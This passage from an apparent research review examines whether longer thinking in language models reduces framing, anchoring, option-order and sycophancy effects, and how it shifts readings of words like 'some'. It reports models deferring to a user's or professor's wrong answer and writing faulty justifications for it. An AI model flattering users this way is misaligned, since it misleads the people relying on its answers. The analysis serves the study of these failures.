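| R1-trained Qwen 14B | 0.826 / 0.365 | 0.690 / 0.703 |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 0.686 / 0.358 | 0.613 / 0.580 |
| R1-trained Llama 70B | 0.717 / 0.697 | 0.624 / 0.650 |
| R1-trained Llama 8B | 0.705 / 0.415 | 0.551 / 0.542 |

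Every reasoning model resisted frames better, by 2 to 46 points, while resistance to anchors changed by at most five points up or down. Knipper and colleagues say that other biases showed no comparable gains. This fits anchoring but overstates the contrast elsewhere, because QwQ-32B was also better than the ordinary 32B model at resisting stereotyped guesses about people's jobs, by 19 points, and at not reading meaning into ambiguous situations, by 17 points.

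The framing result and Kraishan's come from different kinds of question, so they may not conflict. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate, and the biased answer is to choose the second. A model can work out that 11% mortality means 89% success, which makes the first surgeon the better choice. In the benchmark that Kraishan used, a model sees one figure in one wording and rates it on a seven-point scale. No calculation gives the right rating, and the model never sees the other wording to compare it with.

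The scoring differs as well. Knipper and colleagues count an answer that errs in the opposite direction as unbiased, and an irrelevant answer also raises the score. Their program identifies the chosen answer from where the options appear in the reply and how positive the nearby words are. It could misread a long reply that argues for several options before choosing one.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) supports the explanation based on arithmetic. It tested 20 models on choices between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Whether the question involved gains or losses had little effect on their choices but a large effect on those of ordinary models. Those two reasoning models are also in Kraishan's panel, where their ratings shifted with the wording,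 so the difference in results probably has more to do with the questions than with the models.

Their measure treats a model as consistent if its preference reverses between the gain and loss versions. A payoff maximiser would reverse its preference if the loss version turned winnings into losses, but this is different from testing whether a model responds the same way to two descriptions of one outcome. They also used only three pairs of gambles and limited replies to 1,024 tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-R1 averaged in Kraishan's logs. If the limit included R1's reasoning trace, the valid answers would come disproportionately from runs that finished quickly.

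The study compares models and varies how much explanation they had to give, but it does not vary thinking length. Models were typically closer to maximising the average payoff when they wrote a one-sentence justification than when they wrote none or a longer, mathematical one.

A model may not need thinking mode to resist a frame when the question is purely arithmetic. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects with verbal scenarios. It also rewrote those scenarios as mathematical problems for GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, and o3, which does. Both models calculated that the two options were equal and said so in every case, in both the gain and loss versions.

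Extra information seems to help ordinary models less. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let six direct-answering models open cards with further details before choosing. The framing gap fell within the researchers' ten-point threshold in only two of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Many of the details counted against the gamble, and the models mostly opened the cards about worst cases and reliability.

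Framing effects can also depend on whether the model recognises the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect on a classic scenario when the prompt did not name the effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. It may have been reproducing the usual result of such experiments. A longer trace gives a model more room to recognise a textbook experiment, but these results do not show whether longer traces make recognition more likely.

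### Anchors that a model sets for itself

A model's own first guess can act as an anchor. In the earlier example, where gpt-oss-20b became surer of a date, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* also found that with more thinking, the final wrong answers appeared earlier and more often in the traces, frequently with invented details to support them.

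*Value Leakage* (2026) found that longer traces went with less skew towards a model's favoured outcome in its estimates, in most models other than Qwen's. For Claude Opus 4.7 at its "xhigh" effort level, the pattern held in eight of nine questions. But most models also thought for longer when their first estimate fell on the disfavoured side of a threshold. Short traces would then contain more first estimates that the model favoured and left unchanged, so the link between length and skew could arise even if extra thinking corrected nothing. The paper suggests that models anchor on their first estimate.

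Reasoning can also amplify the effect of option order, another irrelevant feature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated preference for one position grew from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B and roughly tripled or quadrupled in two others. In Qwen3 8B, the preference reversed and became stronger, going from +0.305 to −1.141. Reasoning also made choices more deterministic overall, which may account for some of the growth.

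## Does thinking make a model less likely to follow the user's opinion?

Thinking usually makes a model less likely to follow a mistaken user when it lets the model work out the answer for itself. On matters of taste and judgement, where there is no answer to work out, the effect varies between models. The cleanest experiment compares only no thinking and maximum thinking, in two models, so it cannot show how much thinking is enough.

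Sycophancy is a cue effect in which the cue is what the user believes or wants. Researchers either state the user's opinion in the question or have the user push back after the model answers. The second method captures the model's answer before the user's view appears, which makes it easier to separate sycophancy from error.

### Maximum thinking on logic puzzles

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with thinking off, and ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum effort. Each conversation began with a neutral question. The user then pushed a particular answer in three messages, starting with "Hmm, I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." When a question had a right answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The researchers measured how often the model's last reply accepted the user's answer, excluding conversations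 where the model had already given that answer in its first reply.

The benchmark has 200 questions, including 12 logic puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. Each puzzle has a shallow question, where a single clue rules out the user's answer, and a deep question, where the model has to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to rule it out. The researchers computed these minimums with a solver. The table shows the effect of maximum thinking.

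| Measure | Sonnet 5, off | Sonnet 5, maximum | Luna, off | Luna, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep puzzles solved before any pressure | 69.9% | 100.0% | 24.4% | 98.1% |
| Deep puzzles, user's answer accepted at the end | 19.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Personal choices, user's option endorsed at the end | 44.2% | 25.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

Sonnet 5's improvement on the deep puzzles looks larger than the evidence supports. At maximum effort, its replies on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, exceeded the 64,000-token limit and were not counted. In the conversations with results for both settings, the rate at which it gave way to the user fell by only 7.8 points. At the other setting, it had therefore given way most often in the missing conversations, and nobody knows what it would have done in them at maximum effort with enough room to finish.

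Yang and colleagues argue that thinking helped because it let the models solve the puzzles. To test this, they used each model's first answers in the other conversations about the same question to judge whether it could reliably solve the puzzle. With thinking off, the eight models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about deep puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about those they could not. The paper calls the first kind of failure a *flip*, where the model abandons an answer it can reach, and the second *deference*, where it follows a confident user on a problem it cannot solve.

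When a model happened to give the right answer to a puzzle it usually failed, it still followed the user's opinion 38.6% of the time, about as often as when its first answer was wrong (34.7%). This suggests that a model resists the user's opinion because it can check its own answer, not just because it has already committed to one.

### Following the user or guessing again

Some of the apparent deference may be guessing. In 194 of 1,248 conversations about deep puzzles with thinking off, the models gave the user's wrong answer before the user had mentioned it. Luna did this in 35 of 156 conversations (22%). The researchers excluded these conversations, but a model that is guessing could also land on the user's answer later by guessing again.

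A control conversation, in which the user asks the model to reconsider without naming an answer, would settle this. Subtracting the rate at which the model still moved to the wrong answer would give the cue effect. Guessing is unlikely to explain everything, because Luna accepted the user's answer at some point in 59.8% of the remaining conversations and then usually dropped it. Its final rate of 12.5% therefore understates how often the user moved it and may overstate how much influence the user still had at the end.

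The benchmark's linear equations help separate solving a problem from checking an answer, because solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes much more work than substituting the user's solution into them. Without thinking, Luna solved none of the equation problems, yet it accepted the user's solution at the end of only 1.2% of conversations. So a model may not need to solve a problem to resist a wrong answer if it can easily check that answer. But Luna accepted the solution at some point in 27.6% of conversations, so it did not check reliably. The final rate is also low because a random guess would almost never match the user's list of eight numbers.

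Adoption rose with the number of clues needed to refute the user, from 6.4% for one clue to 48.0% for 12 or 16. The puzzles that needed more clues were also bigger, so the rise can't be attributed to clue count alone. But when the two questions were about the same puzzle, adoption was still higher on the deep question in every model, by 7 to 43 percentage points.

At maximum effort, neither model accepted the user's answer on any puzzle or equation, in 548 conversations for Sonnet 5 and 648 for Luna. The user was wrong and both models almost always knew the right answer, so this is correction rather than over-correction. The experiment could not show whether the models would also dismiss a user who had spotted a real mistake.

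### Step-by-step reasoning in older models

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models. They varied the prompt rather than using thinking mode, either demanding an answer with no explanation or asking the model to think step by step. One of the six, o3-mini, reasons privately under both instructions, so for that model the prompt changed only what it wrote in its reply.

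Each question came in three versions: a neutral one, one in which the user said what he thought the answer was, and one in which "a Stanford professor" suggested an answer. The suggested answer was always wrong and differed from the model's answer to the neutral version. The table shows how often the models followed the suggestion on mathematics and general knowledge test questions that they had answered correctly without it.

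| Model | User, direct | User, step by step | Professor, direct | Professor, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced the effect of both suggestions in five models. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it roughly doubled the effect of the user's opinion, even though the questions have answers that can be checked. Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, which is fair for the group but wrong for Claude.

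Part of the benefit came before the models had reasoned at all. When the researchers looked inside the three small open-weight models just before each wrote its first word, the instruction to think step by step had already shifted the models' preference away from the suggested answer. The difference between the two prompts therefore includes an effect of the wording, which makes it weaker evidence of what a longer trace would do.

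Reasoning can also make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. In a smaller test with 100 checkable questions, the user replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy started higher but fell further when it reasoned step by step, from 88% to 60%, compared with 81% to 75% when it answered directly. Accuracy did not fall in o3-mini, so reasoning does not have this effect on every model.

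### Questions with no right answer

If thinking helps by letting a model check the user's claim, it should help less on questions of taste or judgement. Feng and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas, survey questions about social attitudes, and questions about whether an argument is sound. For each model, they counted the cases where it followed the user's suggestion only when answering directly, and the cases where it did so only when reasoning step by step.

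| Model | User: effect removed | User: effect created | Professor: effect removed | Professor: effect created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 225 | 598 | 922 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 315 | 278 | 932 | 103 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 194 | 530 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 624 | 86 | 1,161 | 11 |
| o3-mini | 463 | 63 | 355 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 615 | 329 | 370 |

When the user gave the opinion, reasoning created more sycophancy than it removed in three of the six models, which fits the prediction. On questions with a right answer, it did so only in Claude.

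But the cases that reasoning seemed to create may not all be sycophancy. The paper uses the model's direct answer to the neutral question as its baseline. Many of these questions have only two options, so the suggested option is the one the model did not choose. If the researchers used the same suggested option in the step-by-step runs, any change of answer caused by reasoning would count as following the user, even if the model would have changed its answer without the suggestion. This might explain many of Claude's 615 cases.

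The professor's columns don't fit the prediction. In five models, reasoning removed far more cases of siding with the professor than it created, although a professor's view on whether to report a colleague is no easier to check than the user's. One reason may be that the models followed the professor so often when they answered directly, which left more cases to remove. Many cases still remained after reasoning. By these counts, o3-mini sided with the professor about 71% of the time when asked to reason step by step.

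Yang and colleagues divide questions without a right answer into several groups. How often models agree with the user on these questions seems to depend more on their training than on whether anyone can check the claim. With thinking off, the eight models accepted the user's position in 8.0% of conversations about quantities that nobody has measured, such as the exact number of stars in a faint galaxy, 13.1% of those about contested policies such as gun control, and 77.0% of those about personal choices. The researchers suggest that training teaches models not to invent facts or take political sides, but gives them no reason to disagree about how to spend an evening. Individual models differed widely. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's policy position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%.

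Maximum thinking made Sonnet 5 less agreeable about personal choices, by 17.2 points on the conversations with results for both settings, and left Luna almost unchanged. It is debatable whether the change in Sonnet 5 is an improvement. In one conversation, the user asks whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, then pushes for the bath. His preference is a good reason to recommend the bath, perhaps the best reason. A model that agrees with him has probably weighed his preference correctly, and one that still recommends the walk after thousands of tokens of thinking may be over-correcting. High agreement on these questions is therefore a weak sign of sycophancy, and a failure to reduce it is weak evidence against thinking.

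### How much an appeal to authority adds

The two text-only studies differ on whether authority strengthens the cue. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the professor was usually far more persuasive than the user. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a user who claimed twenty years of study persuaded the model in 15.9% of conversations, compared with 15.0% for a user who only repeated his answer.

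The wording may account for this. In Feng and colleagues' prompts, the user says he thinks he knows the answer "but I'm curious what you think", which invites the model to disagree, while the professor's suggestion doesn't. Yang and colleagues isolate authority better, because they used the same three pushes in every condition and added the claim of expertise in front. But their user makes that claim about himself, and a model may reasonably trust a named university more than an anonymous user. Neither study shows that thinking is less useful against authority. In Feng and colleagues' results for questions with a right answer, reasoning reduced the professor's influence by more percentage points than the user's in every model except Claude.

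### Bad arguments for the user's answer

Even when sycophantic answers become less common, the remaining ones may still be hard to spot. Feng and colleagues examined the reasoning when a model ended on the suggested answer, and found that the model often gave a faulty justification for that answer. Three doctoral students sorted 200 examples by hand. GPT-4o then turned their observations into categories and labelled the rest, and it agreed fairly well with the students.

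In one algebra problem, the options are 12.5, 13 and 12, and the user suggests 12.5. The right answer is 12. Qwen 2.5 wrote a page of working and mistakenly concluded that both unknowns equal 1, which would make the requested sum 2. That is not an option, but the model confidently answered 12.5. Nothing in its working supports 12.5 over the other options, so the answer most likely came from the user's suggestion. A reader who skipped the working could miss this.

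On questions with a right answer, the most common fault was a conclusion that did not follow from the reasoning. Wrong calculations and invented facts were less common. On questions of judgement, the usual fault was a one-sided argument. For example, a user asked whether a novelist who enjoys writing torture scenes should stop, and said he thought the novelist should. Qwen 2.5 listed five considerations, treated each as a reason to worry about the novelist continuing, and agreed with the user.

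These categories describe faults in the reasoning but cannot show that the user's opinion caused them. The researchers sorted only the traces that ended on the suggested answer, and small models make algebra mistakes even when no user suggests an answer. The label "one-sided" is also harsh for a moral dilemma, where a model might find most of the reasons on one side without being swayed by the user. In one printed example of an inconsistent argument, the user correctly suggests 1/128 and the model picks another option, so the example doesn't show sycophancy.

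Feng and colleagues also tracked when the user's suggestion took hold. They split each step-by-step answer from the three small models into ten parts and used a tool that estimates, from the model's internal states, which answer it currently favours. In the answers where reasoning removed the suggestion's effect, the model first leaned towards the suggestion and gradually moved away. In those where reasoning created the effect, the model gradually moved towards the suggestion. Sorting the answers by outcome determined where each group ended up, but the gradual movement is still informative, because the estimates would have stayed flat if the model had settled on an answer before it began to write.

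*Thought Branches* (2025) found a similar build-up with a different method. It took traces that had led to a planted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied them, sentence by sentence, into prompts without the hint. The more of the trace it copied, the more often the model gave the planted answer, and no single sentence caused most of the increase. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint, so the hint seems to have made the models less likely to reconsider. Budget forcing adds that word, so it might restore some of the lost reconsideration and make longer thinking look more helpful than it is.

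### Trace length and sycophantic answers

If thinking steadily weakened the user's influence, longer reasoning traces might end in sycophantic answers less often. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between trace length and sycophancy in five models that reason about images, negative in some models and positive in others. The study did not vary how long the models thought, so traces that started badly could distort the correlation.

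Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is no better as a test. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that o3 gave in to pressure more often than GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode (18.0% vs. 13.0%). But GPT-4.1 accepted claims as true so often from the start that it had little room to become more agreeable, and the two models differ in many ways besides thinking.

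Islam and colleagues' experiment does allow a comparison between kinds of question. They used 462 questions about images, told the models a wrong answer in one of five ways, and counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without pressure. When the wrong answer came with the question, the models accepted it in their reasoning in 64% of cases on yes/no questions about pathology slides, 53% on reading clock faces, 42% on mathematics with diagrams, and 16% on questions that invite racial stereotypes.

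The researchers suggest that a model can gradually talk itself out of what it sees in a slide or on a clock face. The distinction between flips and deference offers a simpler explanation. Without pressure, the five models averaged 60% on the pathology questions, where guessing would give 50%, and the best of them read only 17 of the 62 clocks correctly. Many of the correct pathology answers were probably lucky guesses, and lucky guesses gave almost no protection against pressure on the logic puzzles either. On the stereotype questions, where models resisted best, the published totals imply that four of the five were right about 90% of the time or more.

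The mathematics result is harder to reconcile with the puzzle results. Answers to these problems can be checked, and all five models wrote out reasoning before answering, yet they still followed the user's opinion in two out of five cases. None of them ran at maximum effort, as Sonnet 5 and Luna did, and they solved only 57% of the problems without pressure, presumably some by guessing among the options. Thinking may protect a model only when it does enough of it to settle the question.

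Islam and colleagues also tested cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning under pressure with its own correct reasoning from the neutral version, left the user's claim in the prompt, and asked only for a final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of the mathematics cases and 31.4% of the pathology cases. The mathematics figure may overstate the effect, since correct reasoning about a calculation normally ends by stating the result, which the model could repeat. Even so, the model usually followed the reasoning over the user's claim only when the reasoning contained a derivation.

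Hearing the user's opinion only after answering made Grok 4.2 less likely to follow it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely. In the researchers' second set of conversations, the user made his claim after the model had finished its reasoning and answered. Grok 4.2 gave the user's answer in 11% of these conversations, compared with 37% when the claim came with the question. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 40% to 51%, mostly because it now switched to the user's answer on nearly all of the pathology questions.

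## Does a larger budget change which questions are affected, or only how strongly?

A larger budget can change which questions are affected. The best evidence comes from an October 2026 study of how models understand words such as "some". Thinking pushed answers to some kinds of question one way and answers to other kinds the opposite way. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* claims that extra thinking changes the strength of a bias but not which questions it affects. However, that paper reports only averages, which cannot show whether the affected questions changed.

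### Strength and identity

For question $i$, let $p_i(b)$ be the chance that the model gives the cue's answer at budget $b$. The strength of the bias is the mean of these chances over all $n$ questions:

$$\bar p(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(b).$$

The effect's identity is the set of questions for which $p_i(b)$ is high. Suppose a user's opinion sways a model on 30 of 100 questions at low effort and on 30 different ones at high effort. The effect's strength is the same, but its identity has changed completely. If the opinion sways the model on the same questions but more often, only the strength has changed.

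The answer matters when a developer tests a model at one thinking budget and uses it at another. If a larger budget changes only how strongly questions are affected, the developer can find the vulnerable questions at a small budget and expect the same ones to be vulnerable at a large budget. If it also changes which questions are affected, the model may go wrong at a large budget on a question that was safe at a small one, and the developer couldn't tell this from the average.

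### What the averages leave open

Li, Krishnan and Padman base their claim on how often replies mentioned the unstated condition, such as that the car must be at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it in 87% or 88% of replies at every budget. Suppose that 87 of 100 scenarios produced a mention at each of two budgets. The overlap would be 87 if the scenarios were the same, and 74 if no scenario lacked a mention at both budgets. Two random sets of 87 would share about 76 (0.87 × 0.87 × 100), so even unrelated sets would overlap heavily.

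The 13 scenarios without a mention would be more informative. All 13 would recur if the set had stayed the same, and fewer than two would recur by chance.

The published rates are even less informative, because they are shares of replies rather than scenarios, and the researchers ran each version of a scenario four times at each budget. A rate of 87% could mean that 87 scenarios always produced a mention and 13 never did, or that every scenario had an 87% chance of producing one. In the second case, there would be no fixed set of affected scenarios.

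Nor did the sweep show that extra thinking changes the strength, since each model's Conservative Bias Index hardly moved between budgets.

When the average mention rate changes a lot, many individual scenarios must have changed too. If 50 of 100 scenarios produce a mention in one run and 84 do in another, at least 34 scenarios changed. In the same paper's prompting experiments, instructions to reason raised the mention rate from 30–50% to 84–96%. Going from no prompted reasoning to some must therefore have changed which scenarios produced a mention, whatever a longer budget does after that.

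### A test that would settle it

A researcher could run each question several times at both budgets and count how often the answer changes between them. Some answers would change even at the same budget, because models choose their words partly at random. A question with $p_i = 0.5$ gets a different answer in half of all pairs of runs. The researcher should therefore subtract the rate of change between repeat runs at one budget.

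For one question, the chance that a run at budget $b$ and a run at budget $b'$ give different answers is

$$p_i(b)\,[1 - p_i(b')] + p_i(b')\,[1 - p_i(b)].$$

Two runs at the same budget differ with chance $2p_i(b)[1 - p_i(b)]$. Subtracting the average of the two same-budget rates leaves

$$[p_i(b') - p_i(b)]^2.$$

The mean of this excess over all questions is zero only if the budget moved none of them. If the budget moved every question by the same amount, the mean equals the square of the change in strength. A larger mean implies the budget moved some questions more than others.

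A researcher cannot tell from the excess alone whether the cue came to affect the same questions more strongly or began to affect new ones. To find out, they can rank the questions by $p_i$ at each budget and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The table shows four invented cases with 100 questions each.

| Smaller budget | Larger budget | Answers that change between budgets | Answers that change between repeat runs | Excess | Rank correlation |
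|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions always follow the cue | The same 30 always do | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 1 |
| Every question follows it 30% of the time | No change | 42% | 42% | 0 points | Undefined |
| 60 questions follow it 50% of the time | The same 60 follow it 90% of the time | 30% | 20.4% | 9.6 points | 1 |
| 30 questions always follow it | 30 others always do | 60% | 0% | 60 points | −0.43 |

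The strength is 30% at both budgets in the first, second and fourth cases, so an average could not distinguish them.

With real data, the rank correlation would fall below 1 even if nothing had changed, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of each $p_i$. Four runs, for example, can only give estimates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The correlation between budgets should therefore be compared with the correlation between two sets of runs at the same budget.

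Li, Krishnan and Padman have the repeat runs this test needs, and they say they will release all the replies. They identified mentions by matching words, so a fault in the grading would not affect a test of which scenarios produced mentions. The test would still provide little evidence about longer thinking unless the number of tokens actually used rose with the budget.

### Reading "some" as "not all"

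Someone who says "some students passed" usually means that not all did. Linguists call this inference an *implicature* because the sentence suggests it without stating it, and the sentence would still be true if every student had passed. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking affects such inferences in 40 open-weight and seven closed reasoning models.

Neither reading of "some" is a mistake in itself, so a change of reading is not automatically a correction or an error. However, "some means not all" works like a shortcut, since it is right in most conversations but wrong when the speaker has seen only a few of the results. The study also varies each model's thinking while keeping its weights fixed, and reports different kinds of question separately.

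In a typical question, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the everyday reading and "no" is the literal one. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading 29.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point change from that setting when the researchers stopped its thinking at various limits, for "some" and for "or", which people often take to mean "not both".

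| Thinking allowed | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops (at most 8,192) | −28.2 | −36.4 |

Compared with no thinking, 128 tokens of thinking more than doubles how often "some" gets its everyday reading, while full thinking almost eliminates that reading. An experiment with only two settings can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for other budgets.

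Part of the change at 128 tokens may come from how the researchers stopped the model. They ended the trace with Qwen3's standard stopping phrase, which mentions the user's limited time. At 1,024 tokens, closing the thinking block without the phrase made little difference (−24.4 points versus −21.8).

### Cutting one trace at several points

To find where the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut finished traces at several points, as in *Mid-Think*, and made the model answer from partial traces of 0 to 2,048 tokens. With none of the trace, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time on a larger set of 300 questions, close to its 38.8% with thinking off. The cutting procedure therefore changed the answers little.

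The everyday reading rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel". These percentages reflect what the model answers when interrupted, which may differ from any reading it had settled on internally.

They also found that in 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", the model gave the everyday reading at an early cut and the literal one at the end. Some of these switches may be noise, because a single everyday answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough to count. A model that gave that answer at random 15% of the time would do so at least once in eight cuts 73% of the time. The averages give a safer estimate. The share of everyday readings fell from 52.0% at 128 tokens to 1.1% at the end, so about half the traces must have switched between those two points.

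Not every model shows the early rise. Qwen3-32B's rate of everyday readings of "some" was already 17.2 points lower after 128 tokens and 56.7 points lower at the end. The rate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 61.5% to 9.0%, also without an early rise. Results for Qwen3.5-9B are less certain because the researchers dropped 1,163 of its 1,800 traces for "some", each of which produced an invalid answer at one or more cuts.

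An older study, *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo et al., 2024), also found that a cue's influence depends on the stage of the reasoning. It tested four models on arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant fact, such as one about Judy's mother when the question was about Judy. On school word problems, PaLM 2 used the irrelevant fact 57.9% of the time when it shared a name with the question, compared with 18.4% for a random irrelevant fact. For GPT-4, the rates were 35.5% and 21.1%.

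Aoki and colleagues then wrote problems that needed five steps, supplied the correct steps up to a given point and recorded which fact the model used next. Models chose the irrelevant fact more often when more steps remained, and the effect was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Because the earlier steps were supplied, a model could not build on its own mistakes. The result describes how strongly a cue attracts a model at each step and does not predict what happens when the model thinks for longer than the problem needs. It therefore need not conflict with the two-games example, where Claude Opus 4 had the right answer early and was misled later.

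### Different questions moved in different directions

Thinking made Qwen3-8B read "some" and "or" literally, but it also helped the model with other inferences. The table gives the change from no thinking to full thinking, in percentage points. The first four rows show the change in how often the model gave the everyday reading, and the other rows show the change in accuracy.

| Kind of question | Example or description | Change |
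|---|---|---|
| "Some" | Not all | −28.2 |
| "Or" | Not both | −36.4 |
| Modal verbs | Words for possibility or necessity | −12.5 |
| Scales of adjectives | "Adequate" suggests "not good" | +5.5 |
| Indirect answers, first set | "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." | +6.5 |
| Indirect answers, second set | "Do you want a new challenge?" "I've been so bored at work." | +17.5 |
| Figurative language | What a metaphor means | +10.7 |
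| Presuppositions | What a sentence takes for granted | +22.2 |

The gain on the first set of indirect answers could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The gains on the second set and on figurative language were reliable.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether the two groups diverged as the thinking budget grew, which bears more directly on which questions are affected than comparing thinking on with thinking off. The groups diverged reliably in Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. In Qwen3-32B the trend had the same direction but was not statistically significant.

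The researchers suggest that models spend their thinking on checking what a sentence strictly entails. That check rules out "not all", which "some" does not entail, but it does not rule out the implied meaning of "I wore gloves", which a listener can only reach by working out why the speaker said it. Some experiments on people suggest that the everyday reading of "some" as "not all" takes extra effort, though others dispute this. If thinking tokens worked like human effort, longer thinking should have made that reading more common.

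Opposite changes can also occur within one kind of question. Thinking reduced how often Qwen3.8-27B used the everyday reading of "some" by 16.7 points on average. The rate fell by 59.7 points when both sentences in the question were negative, but rose by 56.2 points when only the first was. In Qwen3-14B, the average change across all the questions in this test set was +0.5 points, although the rate fell by 21.8 points for "some" and 13.1 for "or". The researchers had preregistered that average as a test of their hypothesis, and it did not meet their criterion.

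### Do the models become better or just more literal?

A careful listener would infer "not all" when the speaker has checked every case, but not when the speaker has checked only a few. Kou and colleagues wrote paired scenarios that differ in what the speaker knows. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday "not all" reading 84.0 points more often when the speaker knew everything, and at high effort the gap was 62.5 points. More effort therefore made this model less sensitive to what the speaker knew, although the gap remained large. Qwen3-32B hardly distinguished the two cases even with thinking on (a gap of 4.2 points). Thinking did not replace a crude rule with better judgement in either model.

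The everyday readings of "some" or "or" became less common in 30 of the 40 open-weight models. Four models moved the other way, one shifted only in a yes/no format, and five showed no significant change. GPT-5 read "some" as "not all" 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way when thinking was on, by 8.9 points in the Pro model and 16.9 in Flash, though the researchers tested it only with yes/no questions.

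The answer format affects these results. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the everyday reading of "some" 21.2 points more often in the yes/no format, but 5.1 points less often when it had three options. Much of the rise came from a general tendency to answer "yes". Qwen3-8B may instead have shifted towards "no", which would explain some of the fall in its everyday readings in the original format. When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer, thinking raised that answer by 22.7 points. With three options and no yes/no labels, its everyday reading of "some" still fell by 34.0 points, but that format asks whether one sentence follows from another, which may itself encourage a literal reading.

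Thinking can also appear to have little effect because training has already changed the answer a model gives without it. In the released OLMo-3 checkpoints, the rate of the everyday reading of "some" without thinking fell from 75.6% in the base model to 39.7% after training on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, starting from the same base model, left the rate at 78.2%. Later in the thinking model's training, the further drop caused by thinking shrank from 32.1 points to 2.6. If results are flat across budgets, training may therefore have already changed the model's immediate answer.

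The opening of a trace seems to matter as well as its length. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers began Qwen3.5-9B's trace with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey. This raised the share of everyday readings of "some" from 1.3% to 44.9%, while a neutral sentence about careful reasoning raised it only to 11.5%. They also had Qwen3-8B answer questions about "some" and "or" from the first 128 tokens of the trace. On questions where the everyday reading was intended, this raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5%, so most answers were still literal.

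### Correct answers gained and lost

Experiments without a planted cue can also show whether thinking changes which questions a model gets right. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One test, HiToM, contains stories about moved objects and deceptive characters. Its hardest questions involve four levels of belief, such as what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks.

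Of these hardest questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without it. Thinking therefore raised the number of correct answers from 97 to 107, but it changed whether the answer was correct on 88 questions. Of the questions with two levels of belief, the model answered 87 correctly in both modes and 101 in only one.

The two sets of correct answers are related. At the easiest level, the model answered 233 questions correctly in both modes, so that level has at least 233 questions. If the hardest level has as many, chance would give at most about 45 shared correct answers, fewer than the 58 observed. The researchers also had the models choose the most probable word each time, which should make repeat runs similar. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 88 changes, though a direct comparison with repeat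 runs would be better evidence.

Some of these errors may come from traces that hit a limit on output length before the model answered. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Cut-off traces would also explain why Qwen3-8B reached 70.6% accuracy when its thinking was stopped at 1,500 tokens and it was forced to answer, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted thinking and 55.8% with none. The 39 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly only without thinking could include cut-off traces too.

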